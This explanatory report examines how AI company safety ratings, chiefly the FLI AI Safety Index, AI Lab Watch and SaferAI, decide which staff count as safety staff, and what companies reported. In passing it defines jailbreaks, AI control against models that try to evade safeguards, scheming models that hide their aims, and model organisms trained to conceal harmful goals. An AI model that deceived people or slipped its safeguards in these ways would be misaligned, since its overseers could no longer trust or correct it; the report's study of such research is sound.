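# Which staff count as safety staff in AI lab ratings

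## What is an AI lab rating, and what is a safety headcount?

An AI lab rating, also called a scorecard or index, is a published assessment in which outsiders score or grade AI developers on their safety practices. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are usually called labs, though most are now large commercial firms or parts of one. A safety headcount is the number of people a developer employs on safety, under a stated rule about who counts.

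Raters want a safety headcount because it is evidence of what a company spends on safety, which may differ a good deal from what it promises. But payrolls don't separate safety staff from other staff, so raters have to decide whom to count. A researcher who studies how models deceive, an engineer who builds a filter against misuse and a moderator who reads abusive conversations all do work that could be called safety work.

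### Two ratings and their makers

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. The first edition, published in November 2024, graded six companies. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. FLI chose them by their models' places on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by their continued investment in new models. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

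The rating is openly meant to put pressure on AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argues in its two-page summary that competition may reward profit over safety, and that a public comparison gives companies a reputational reason to do better. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, says this is working. He told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that FLI's survey of the companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of them had now answered it. This is thin evidence, because answering a questionnaire shows only that a company cares about its grade, and xAI, which had answered in earlier editions, did not answer this time.

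Besides rating labs, FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts who assign the grades share its worries, according to Axios. Many researchers think those worries are justified, but a reader may still want to know that the graders hold them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* explains that the grades do not measure how safely a particular model performs in use, because they combine technical testing with governance, transparency and preparation for severe failures. A company's staffing is relevant because FLI rates the company's conduct.

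AI Lab Watch (2025) is a much smaller project, a website by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Stein-Perlman lists actions that companies could take against such risks, collects public information on what they have done, and gives each company a percentage score. In July 2025 the site covered seven companies. Anthropic scored 27%, DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, while Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all scored 5% or less. Each category of action has a fixed weight in the total score, from 27% for risk assessment down to 6% for planning.

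On the site, Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses "the words more than the numbers". *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the current version, describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. One reader replied by asking what a score of 100%, or of 37%, was supposed to mean, which is a fair question about any rating of this kind.

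AI Lab Watch had last been updated in September 2025, about ten months before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its Summer 2026 edition. FLI's rating still uses the site's record of the safety research that companies have published, and adds later papers and the companies that Stein-Perlman left out. So when the two ratings agree about a company's research, that is partly because they use the same list.

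### How FLI arrives at a grade

FLI's team gathers the evidence and an outside panel grades it. For the Summer 2026 edition, the team collected material up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: research papers, policy documents, news reports, and the "model cards" in which companies describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. The team also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, one of which concerns the size of its safety research teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. The team then sorted all the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

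| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside checks on those tests |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for identifying and treating severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring and research aimed at extreme risks |
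| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, stance on regulation |

The panel has seven members, most of them university researchers in machine learning or AI governance. It includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer reads the evidence in the domains that match their expertise and gives every company a letter grade in each. The grading scale sets absolute standards, so a company does not earn a good grade merely by being better than its rivals. Reviewers decide how to weight the indicators within a domain, so one may give most weight to published research and another to internal monitoring. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential.

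Each letter grade has a value, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. FLI averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. In Summer 2026, Anthropic received a C+ (2.66), OpenAI a C (2.28), Google DeepMind a C (2.01), Meta a D+ (1.32), Z.ai a D- (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud a D- (0.87). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) each received an F.

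Because the six domains count equally, an indicator in a domain of four can affect the overall score more than one in a domain of ten. Averaging also limits the effect of any one reviewer's grade. Suppose that all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company from C to B. The domain score rises by a seventh of a point, about 0.14, and the overall score by a sixth of that, a little over 0.02. That would be enough to raise OpenAI's score of 2.28 to the value of a C+, which is only 0.02 higher. When fewer than seven reviewers grade a domain, each grade has more weight.

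None of the 37 indicators is a staff count, but staffing can still affect grades at the reviewers' discretion. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud gained slightly in the Safety Frameworks domain because reviewers recognized that they had dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a safety framework. FLI's first recommendation to xAI is to build "a substantial safety team", since it found no evidence of a meaningful one. FLI does not specify how many points a team adds or how large it must be to count as substantial.

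### Why count staff, and what a count requires

One reason to count safety staff is that companies can easily withdraw their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came near certain danger thresholds. Staff are harder to fake than a pledge, and keeping them on safety work means paying their salaries and giving up the work they could have done on the company's next product. A headcount is therefore evidence of the resources a company commits, which raters seldom get. FLI concedes, for example, that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

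Most headcounts come from the companies themselves. FLI says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Even a truthful figure means little unless readers know how the company counted, which involves three choices.

The first question is whom to count in the numerator. A narrow count includes only staff on technical safety research teams, which study how to make AI systems safe. A broad count adds some or all of the other staff who work to prevent problems for a product or company. For example, FLI credits Alibaba Cloud with a two-layer safety strategy, with one layer in the team that builds its Qwen models and the other in Alibaba's security team. Anyone counting its safety staff would have to decide whether to include staff in the second layer.

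A raw safety headcount favors big companies, so a rater may prefer the safety share, which is the safety headcount divided by a stated total. That total could be all employees, only technical staff, or only the people who work on AI models. The choice makes a moderate difference for a company that does little except build models, but an enormous one for Meta, which employs tens of thousands of people to run social networks and sell advertising. Google DeepMind raises a related problem, since some of the people who protect its models may work elsewhere in Google.

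The last choice is whether to count heads or full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two people at half time make one. Heads are easier to count, and outsiders can try to count them from public profiles and author lists. FTEs are a closer measure of a company's effort, but only the company knows how its people divide their time. With either unit, someone who works with two teams may be counted twice. The usual remedy is a primary-team rule, which counts each person once, in the team they mainly belong to. FLI uses this rule in its survey.

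A company can truthfully report very different safety percentages, depending on which staff it counts and what total it divides by. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 800 are technical staff. Fifty people work in technical safety research, 70 engineers build protections into its products, and 130 people enforce its usage rules. The narrow count is 50, or 2.5% of all employees. The broad count is 250, or 12.5%. Counting the researchers and engineers together and dividing by technical staff alone gives 15%. If 20 of the 50 researchers spend half their time on other things, the narrow count falls to 40 FTEs, or about 2% of all employees, though strictly the total should be in FTEs as well.

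### The staff in dispute

The counting boundary is the rule that decides who counts toward the safety headcount. Eight groups of staff fall near it, and they are easiest to understand in roughly the order they work on a new model.

Alignment and interpretability researchers may start work before that model exists. Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does. For example, a researcher might train a small model to conceal a harmful goal, then test whether a proposed detection method can find it.

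Capability testers find out what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. A tester might connect the model to a mock corporate network and record how far it can break in without human help.

Post-training engineers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and shape how it responds to people. One engineer might prepare examples that teach the model to refuse to help grow a dangerous pathogen but still help a student with microbiology homework. The same engineer may spend much of the week making the model more useful or more pleasant to talk to.

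Safeguards engineers build protections around the model. A typical example is a classifier, a second, usually smaller model that scans requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. They also deal with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. This kind of work is called product safety, which means keeping a released product from causing harm now.

Moderators begin their work once the public is using the model. They belong to what companies call trust and safety, the staff who write and enforce usage rules, investigate abuse and review content. A moderator might read a conversation that an automatic filter flagged as possible fraud and decide whether to close the account.

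Security staff protect the company's systems, including the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model elsewhere. Their work includes restricting which employees can reach the servers that hold the weights and checking the access logs for unusual activity.

Policy staff deal with governments and with the company's public commitments. When a state legislature considers a bill on AI safety, someone in this group drafts the company's comments, which may support the bill or try to weaken it.

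Red-team contractors attack a model to find its weak points, usually shortly before release. A developer might hire a virologist for three weeks to try to get dangerous laboratory instructions out of an unreleased model and write down what worked. The virologist may well be employed by an outside firm, and so not appear on any list of the developer's employees.

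## What does the FLI AI Safety Index ask companies to count, and what have they answered?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks companies about their safety staff in a survey it sends before each edition. It introduced the current survey for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), replacing a longer 2024 questionnaire that focused less on how companies manage risk. FLI kept the new questions unchanged for the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and changed little for Summer 2026. The wording about safety teams has stayed the same since Summer 2025.

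### The question, part by part

FLI puts the question to any company with one or more teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", and it gives six examples of what such teams study. Three are mechanistic interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and tests of alignment. The others are scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check directly), AI control (safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to get around them), and risk modeling (working out how a model might cause harm and how likely that is).

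The company then writes a paragraph about each team, giving its name, mission and approximate number of technical staff. The mission description should distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking or fundamental research. FLI's examples of product safety are jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Its examples of forward-looking research are mechanistic interpretability and "model organisms of misalignment", which are models that researchers train to have a harmful trait, such as deceiving users, so that they can study it.

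FLI asks companies to count safety staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), to include only researchers and research engineers, and to list each person once, under their primary team. The first and last instructions can conflict. A researcher who spends three days a week on safety and two on a product would be 0.6 of an FTE by time, but counts as one under the primary-team rule. FLI probably means that companies should adjust for part-time contracts but not for divided duties, though it doesn't explain this. The difference may not matter much for an approximate figure.

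The words "focused primarily" can distort the count more, because they apply to whole teams. Suppose one company has a team of 30 people who spend 60% of their time on safety research, and another has a team of 30 who spend 40%. That is equivalent to 18 people working full-time on safety at the first company and 12 at the second. But only the first team is primarily a safety team, so the companies would report 30 and 0.

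FLI does not ask for a company's total staff, so readers have to find that number elsewhere to calculate what share of staff work on safety. It also does not set a date for the count, which matters because AI companies hire and reorganize quickly. A team that existed when the survey went out may have a new name by the time the grades appear.

### Who is out, and who might be in

The question implicitly excludes most of the people in a broad count. Moderators and policy staff are neither researchers nor research engineers. Staff who guard a company's servers may be highly technical, but FLI's examples don't include security. Contractors are harder to place, because FLI refers to "technical staff" without specifying who employs them. An agency research engineer who works full time on interpretability could reasonably be counted or left out.

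OpenAI seems to understand the boundary in roughly this way. In Summer 2026, it used the survey's last question, which asks for any additional information, to describe its mental health tests, policy proposals and security programs. It did not mention them in its answer about teams.

The question also excludes some people who do safety research, such as a researcher who studies deception in models but whose primary team trains new models. So a company that spreads its safety researchers among its other teams will report fewer of them than a company that gathers them in one department, even if the same number of people do the same work. FLI's count would therefore penalize an arrangement that some managers think is better for safety because it puts an expert beside the people building the model.

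FLI's wording is least clear about product safety staff. It asks about research teams, then asks which of those teams work on RLHF, jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers, but much of that work is ordinary engineering. A company that read the question strictly would count a team researching new defenses against jailbreaks but not the engineers who maintain existing ones, while a company that read it loosely would count both. RLHF is the hardest case because companies use it to make models helpful and pleasant as well as safe, which gives them some grounds for counting their entire post-training team.

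Capability testers certainly count as safety staff, since FLI names dangerous capability evaluations as a topic of technical safety research. But FLI does not mention evaluations in its examples of either product safety or forward-looking research. A test used to decide whether a company can release a model next week looks like product safety, while a test for an ability that no model yet has looks forward-looking, and one team often does both. FLI asks for only one number per team, so readers cannot split a mixed team between the two categories.

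### What the companies answered

The table shows every answer in the three editions. "No survey" means the company did not return the survey, and "blank" means it returned the survey but FLI shows no answer to this question. The Summer 2025 edition lists Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No survey | Named four areas "and more"; no number | Same answer |
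| OpenAI | "Multiple teams"; no number | Named two leaders and seven subteams or projects; no number | Same, with one more subteam; no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Named its teams; no number |
| xAI | 3 FTEs in one team, 1 in another | Blank | No survey |
| Z.ai | Declined as confidential | 20–30 FTEs in three teams | 10+ FTEs in one team |
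| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | No survey | No survey |
| DeepSeek | No survey | No survey | No survey |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | No survey |

FLI rated companies 24 times across these editions and received 13 completed surveys. Only three of those surveys include a staff number, and they came from two companies, xAI and Z.ai, neither of which has scored above a D overall. None of the three top-rated companies has given a number, so FLI's survey cannot show which of them has the most safety researchers.

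xAI came closest to answering as FLI had asked. In Summer 2025 it reported a team called "AI Safety Engineer", with three FTEs, and a Product Safety team with one. It placed the second team's work, such as jailbreak prevention, under immediate product safety. But it described the first as doing both fundamental research and improvements to its models, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. So xAI had at most three people on forward-looking safety research, and in terms of time probably fewer. It left the question blank in Winter 2025, although it answered others nearby, and did not return the survey in 2026.

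Z.ai's answers illustrate how hard it is to interpret a headcount without knowing which staff it covers. In Summer 2025 the company told FLI that the matter was confidential. About four months later it reported "20~30" for its evaluation, safety and post-training teams combined, and said it preferred not to describe their missions. In Summer 2026 it reported "10+" for a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers.

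Z.ai's two figures cover different teams, so they don't show that it cut its safety staff by half or more. The earlier figure includes post-training engineers who may have spent most of their time on other things. The later figure, "10+", has no upper limit, so it is consistent with the earlier one. On a strict reading of FLI's question, Z.ai should arguably have reported no one in 2026, because a team that does only product safety is not primarily a research team. Depending on the reading, Z.ai's safety headcount could be zero, about ten, or as many as thirty.

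OpenAI's answers have become longer but no more precise. In Summer 2025, it wrote one sentence saying that multiple teams worked on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance. The later answers name the heads of its Safety Systems and Alignment groups and list what OpenAI calls "subteams and projects". These include interpretability, safety oversight and control, and work against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. The 2026 answer adds Preparedness, a group concerned with severe risks. The list mixes teams with projects, so a reader cannot count the teams, and it does not show how many people work on each project. Almost everything on it is research by FLI's definition.

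Anthropic's list is shorter but includes both safety research and product safety. It named alignment science, interpretability, its frontier red team and safeguards. For safeguards it linked to two pages, one about a safeguards research team and the other about how the company builds protections for its model Claude. The research team clearly fits FLI's question, but the other page describes product safety work, and the people who do it may not belong to a research team. Anthropic introduced the list by saying it began as a safety research lab, which doesn't help establish how many safety staff it has.

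Meta replied for the first time in 2026. It named a group in Meta Superintelligence Labs that works on preparedness, red teaming and alignment, as well as an AI Security Team, and linked to the safety report for its model Muse Spark. FLI had not listed security among its examples, and the team's name alone doesn't show whether Meta used a broader definition or the team does the kind of research FLI meant.

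Google DeepMind seems to have skipped this whole part of the survey in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026 it answered other questions in the same part, including one on its safety framework, but there is again no answer about teams. FLI's 2026 table contains at least one copying mistake, since OpenAI's answer to the preceding question is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. An answer from Google DeepMind could therefore have gone missing, but the company more likely did not give one, because its answer was blank in the previous edition too.

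Only Zhipu gave a reason for withholding its numbers, so we can only guess why the larger companies withheld theirs. Time pressure is not a convincing explanation, because FLI gave companies about three weeks in mid-2025, which should be enough for an approximate figure, and OpenAI has now received the same question three times.

### How an answer can reach a grade

FLI gives its reviewers all the survey answers, along with grading sheets that set out the evidence on each company. A staff number in the survey can therefore influence a grade. FLI also copies some survey answers into the grading sheets, so reviewers see them when grading a particular domain.

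In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put companies' answers about teams in its Safety Frameworks domain, which it based on indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The answers appeared in a row on "culture", which covers whether a company encourages a careful attitude to severe risks, for instance by protecting employees who report problems. Z.ai's entry consisted entirely of its three teams and their 20 to 30 full-time-equivalent technical staff. FLI described these staff as being "for safety teams", including those in post-training. Anthropic's entry mentioned its research teams after its procedures for raising concerns. OpenAI had sent a similar list of teams, but its entry left them out.

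Staff numbers would have fit more naturally a few rows earlier in the grading sheet, where FLI cites a part of the Code under which companies should give those who manage severe risks enough people, money and computing power. But the evidence in that row covers who decides whether to release a model, and no company's entry includes a staff figure.

Z.ai's answer appears to have helped it. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all lacked a published safety framework, but Z.ai scored 0.88 in the domain, a D-, while the other two scored 0.55, an F. FLI reported that reviewers had recognized Z.ai's investment in its safety team and its commitment to inform regulators if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. If these two things explain the whole difference of 0.33, the team added less than that to the domain score. Each domain is a sixth of the overall score, so the team would have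 added less than 0.06 to the total. That is a small effect, but Z.ai led Meta by only 0.02 in that edition.

Having a safety team seems to have mattered more than the number of staff reported. Z.ai reported a lower figure in Summer 2026, but its grade for Safety Frameworks was still D-. Alibaba Cloud gained the same small credit for its safety team, though it has never returned the survey and so has never given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a number. FLI published only letter grades for each domain in that edition, so Z.ai may have lost a fraction of a point without its letter grade changing.

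Companies can also get credit for the survey without answering this question, because one indicator in the Information Sharing domain is whether a company returned the survey at all. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI, Zhipu and OpenAI had all received this credit, even though Zhipu had refused to discuss its teams and OpenAI had given no number. A company with a small safety team therefore has little reason to report the team's size, and a low figure may attract criticism.

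### Papers instead of people

FLI's Technical AI Safety Research indicator, in the Existential Safety domain, uses publications rather than the staff numbers. In Summer 2025, FLI summarized the indicator as whether companies publish research that could help reduce extreme risks. Later editions give a full definition and a count of publications for each company.

To qualify, a publication must plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from misaligned AI. Work on interpretability, scalable oversight, dangerous capability tests and model organisms counts, as does work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. FLI excludes research mainly about making models more capable, papers on hallucinations, and model cards. Code, data and model weights can also qualify, but companies usually release them with a paper. FLI bases its count on an AI Lab Watch list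 that runs to July 2025, which it extended to November 8, 2025 for the Winter edition and to May 31, 2026 for the Summer edition.

The table sets these counts beside the companies' grades for Existential Safety, with the numerical scores where FLI published them.

| Company | Grade, Summer 2025 | Grade, Winter 2025 | Grade, Summer 2026 | Publications, Winter 2025 | Publications, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
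| Anthropic | D (1.00) | D (1.22) | D+ | 34 | 46 |
| OpenAI | F (0.67) | D (1.00) | D+ | 19 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | D- (0.77) | D (1.15) | D | 30 | 40 |
| Meta | F (0.33) | F (0.33) | F | 6 | 9 |
| xAI | F (0.23) | F (0.40) | F | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | F (0.00) | F (0.33) | F | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | F (0.00) | F | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.00) | F (0.00) | F | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F | Not rated | 0 |

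The three companies with the most publications have the best grades, and in Winter 2025 their scores followed the same order as their publication counts. In Summer 2026, OpenAI had 12 fewer publications than Google DeepMind but received a higher grade. The publication indicator is only one of four that reviewers weigh in the domain. The others cover a company's strategy, its monitoring of models that its own staff use, and its support for outside researchers. FLI's definition of the last indicator does include a count of people as possible evidence: the number of mentors a company provides to research training programs. The 2026 grading sheet describes these programs but doesn't give the number of mentors.

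FLI reasons that safety research reflects a meaningful investment in understanding and reducing risks, and that publishing it lets outsiders check the work and build on it. Publications are also easier for the public to look up than staff numbers. In Summer 2025 FLI said it chose indicators partly because they had enough public evidence and could be clearly defined. A staff count would do badly on both criteria, which is probably why FLI has not made it an indicator.

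Still, publications are a poor substitute for a headcount. xAI and Z.ai have both reported safety staff to FLI, but neither has a publication on the list. Their staff may have done useful safety work, such as improving a classifier, without producing a paper. FLI invites companies to include such work in the survey, but gives it no credit in the indicator that most resembles the survey question. Research that a company keeps private gets no credit either. And because a short paper counts as much as the result of a year's work by a large team, the totals do not show how many people a company has on safety research.

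### What reviewers have said about teams

Reviewers have commented on safety teams even without staff numbers. In the harshest comment, from Summer 2025, one reviewer wrote that OpenAI's focus on safety had declined over the previous year and that "it has lost most of its researchers in this area". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also pointed to high turnover and to unmet commitments on Superalignment, a project announced in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's grade for Existential Safety fell to an F. FLI's first recommendation to the company was to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". It listed this among the changes that would take "relatively modest effort", which seems optimistic if most of the researchers had left.

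A headcount could have tested the reviewer's claim. OpenAI could have reported any replacements for the people it lost in its survey answer, but the single sentence it sent contained no number. The grade therefore rested on reports of departures, which are evidence that people left but do not show how many remained or how many the company had hired since.

In Winter 2025 OpenAI's score rose from 0.67 to 1.00, and FLI no longer mentioned the team in its recommendations. OpenAI had also sent the longer answer naming its leaders and lines of work. The higher score is weak evidence that OpenAI had rebuilt the team, because Google DeepMind gained slightly more in the same period and Z.ai gained the same amount. Two new reviewers had joined the panel, so part of the general rise may come from a change in who was grading.

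FLI attributed the lead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in that edition largely to their published research and their frameworks for managing severe risks. It said xAI and Meta had shown no evidence of more than minimal investment in safety research. In the Summer 2026 edition, reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit safety strategy, but placed them above the rest because of their longer research records and their support for outside researchers.

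In 2026, FLI advised xAI to build a substantial safety team. This is the clearest case in which a staff number might have changed what the raters wrote. xAI had told FLI a year earlier that its team had four people, but it did not return the 2026 survey. Reviewers may have thought four too few to be meaningful, the team may have shrunk or disappeared, or xAI may have hired many more people without reporting them. FLI acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

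## What do AI Lab Watch and independent staff counts include?

The largest AI companies have not given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a staff headcount, although its survey includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The nonprofit SaferAI and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch rate companies without a headcount. A few researchers and journalists estimate one from public sources, such as team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research papers, or from what former employees remember.

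### What AI Lab Watch credits

Stein-Perlman launched the scorecard in 2024 and rewrote it from scratch in 2025. Neither version seems to award points for the number of people a company employs on safety. In the 2025 version, staffing affects the score mainly through the "Boosting safety research" category, which has a weight of 14%. Here AI Lab Watch asks companies to do and publish safety research aimed at extreme risks. It also asks them to mentor outside researchers and give them deep access to models, such as the ability to retrain a model or look at its internal activity.

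Like FLI's publication count, these criteria mainly reward research output. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 68% in the category, DeepMind 56%, OpenAI 37%, Meta 28%, Microsoft 15% and DeepSeek 8%. xAI scored 0%, although it had told FLI that it had four safety staff.

The category affects overall scores more than its weight suggests because companies scored so badly in the others. Anthropic's 68% in the category gave it about 9.5 of its 27 overall points, and Meta's 28% gave it almost 4 of its 5. Most of Meta's overall score therefore depends on Stein-Perlman's judgment about which papers count as safety research.

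When the first version came out, one critic objected to the site's claim that companies outside the top few published almost no alignment research, pointing out that Meta publishes dozens of papers it describes that way. The critic suspected that most of Meta's papers were about making models more capable, but thought the same of some work that the site accepted. The critic argued that neither an author's social circle nor the word "alignment" in a title should decide whether a paper counts. That seems right, and anyone who counts people instead of papers has to make the same judgment about their work.

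The 2024 version came a little closer to counting staff. According to the same critic, it gave a company points for having someone work on scalable oversight, twice as many as for red teaming, which outsiders can at least assess. A company with one researcher on scalable oversight would presumably get the same points as a company with fifty. The critic also thought that two other categories, on scalable alignment and on the company's alignment program, rewarded much the same thing. Another reader treated the alignment program category as a measure of whether a team existed, asking whether OpenAI's score should fall to zero now that the company had dissolved its Superalignment team.

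Stein-Perlman's *What AI companies should do*, on AI Lab Watch, covers security, control of models that might scheme, prevention of misuse, planning, safety research and dealings with governments. It advises companies to let their staff discuss AI risks in public, but it doesn't recommend a number of staff or ask companies to hire or to disclose their headcount. A related post, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, describes the help companies give outside researchers, such as free use of their models and mentoring. It credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with mentoring through MATS, a training program for new safety researchers. Those trainees don't belong in either company's headcount, though some papers they write with their mentors may appear on the company's list of publications.

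Stein-Perlman probably left staff numbers out because outsiders can't check them. He told readers in 2024 that criteria should ideally be open to objective evaluation, with few opaque judgment calls. When a reader argued that Google protects its systems better than younger companies do, he agreed, but said the quality of security was hard to capture from public information. Safety staffing is also hard to assess that way.

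He has been open about how much the scores depend on judgment. When readers of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why what was just a collection of information needed so many percentages, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that more cautious designs would convey less. Someone who had helped design the site added that the numbers help visitors find the categories where companies differ most. These are good reasons to show a large gap, such as Anthropic's 68% and xAI's 0% for research, but weaker reasons to show a small one, such as Anthropic's 27% and DeepMind's 21% overall, which a few different judgments could close. The scores date from July 2025, so they don't reflect anything the companies have done since.

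### What SaferAI asks about risk staff

The critic of the first AI Lab Watch scorecard also asked why it gave no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. SaferAI gives points for both kinds of role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A quarter of the total score is for risk governance, meaning who makes and who checks decisions about risk.

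Six of the governance criteria are about whether a company has particular people or bodies in place. The table gives five companies' July 2025 scores, as they appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

| Does the company have... | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
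| A risk committee of managers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| A committee advising management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| People who can advise and challenge management | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| A central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An internal audit function involved in AI governance | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these criteria depends on the number of staff. Anthropic's 75% in the first row comes from a single post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to train or release a model and ensuring that the company's safety policy has enough resources. Those resources could include staff, but the criterion sets no minimum. A central risk function is a department that coordinates all of a company's risk management. The chipmaker NVIDIA, one of the twelve companies in the full assessment, scored highest on that criterion,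 with 50%, because its framework mentions teams that manage risk and have the authority to intervene, though it did not have to state their size.

A criterion on open-ended red teaming, in which people look for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for, comes closer to requiring a headcount. A framework earns full credit only if it describes the internal red team's resources, time and access and explains why they are adequate. It should also state what expertise the team needs and show that the team has it. A company could meet part of this criterion by stating how many testers it employs and for how long. No company scored above 10% for identifying unknown risks.

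A perfect answer on risk staff would hardly change a company's rating. The risk officer criterion is a sixth of a category that makes up a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the overall rating. The criterion is therefore worth about 0.8% of the rating, and Anthropic's 75% on it contributed roughly 0.6 of a point to its total of 34.

A narrow count would also leave out most of the staff that SaferAI looks for, such as risk officers, auditors and committee members, who review other people's decisions and need not do research. A company with 200 alignment researchers but nobody independent to challenge its managers would do badly on SaferAI's criteria, while one with no safety researchers could do well if its framework described a risk officer, a committee and an audit department. The first company would have the higher count under FLI's survey question, which covers only researchers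 and research engineers.

SaferAI also scores documents rather than workplaces. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, leaving out research papers and model cards, partly because companies that publish a great deal would otherwise have an advantage. This helped put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch put DeepMind far ahead. Reading only the frameworks also makes the scores sensitive to wording. By December 2025, DeepMind's score for having a committee that advises management had dropped from 90% to 10%. DeepMind may still have the committee, since vaguer language in a new framework, or a stricter reading of the old one, would have the same effect on the score as disbanding it.

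### Counting from team pages and research agendas

To estimate how many safety staff a company employs, most people start by finding the names of its safety teams on its website. They then look for a list of each team's members and add people who appear on the team's recent publications. Large companies seldom list everyone, so the person counting often has to read a team's research agenda and guess how many people the work would take.

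An independent researcher used this approach in 2025 to estimate the size of the whole AI safety field. For each organization, the researcher looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent output, then made what they called an intuitive guess. Only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability counted. The researcher estimated that there were about 600 FTEs in technical work, at 67 active organizations, and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical estimate included 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

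Readers soon challenged the company figures. One was surprised that Anthropic and DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers and asked about the criteria. The researcher explained the full-time rule and conceded that the figures might be too low, because these companies had grown quickly and might have many people who work on safety part of the time. Another reader believed DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, at least a third more than the estimate. Two informed people can therefore disagree by ten or more about the same company, even before they argue about whether to count moderators or security staff. This doesn't show that the full-time rule was a bad one.

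Because of the full-time rule, the estimate in practice counts only members of dedicated teams, even though it is given in FTEs. Four researchers who each spend a quarter of their week on safety add nothing to it.

Readers also found errors that affect the total. The list included the research group Apart Research twice, at 10 and at 40 FTEs, and the researcher promised to remove the duplicate. The model used for the historical figures treated every organization as if it had always been its present size, so DeepMind had 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010. The model put the whole field at about 50 people in 2015, but someone who had been in the field then remembered at most 30, and the researcher agreed that the model's figure was too high. An estimate built this way can't show whether a company has expanded or cut its safety team.

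Another reader objected that the latest total might be too low. Each revision had raised the figures for past years, apparently because the researcher kept finding people who had been missed. If that pattern continued, the reader suggested, the true number might be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The researcher replied that the new version covered more organizations and used the cruder growth model, both of which would raise the past figures. This explains part of the pattern, but organizations missing from the first list are the kind of omission the reader had in mind.

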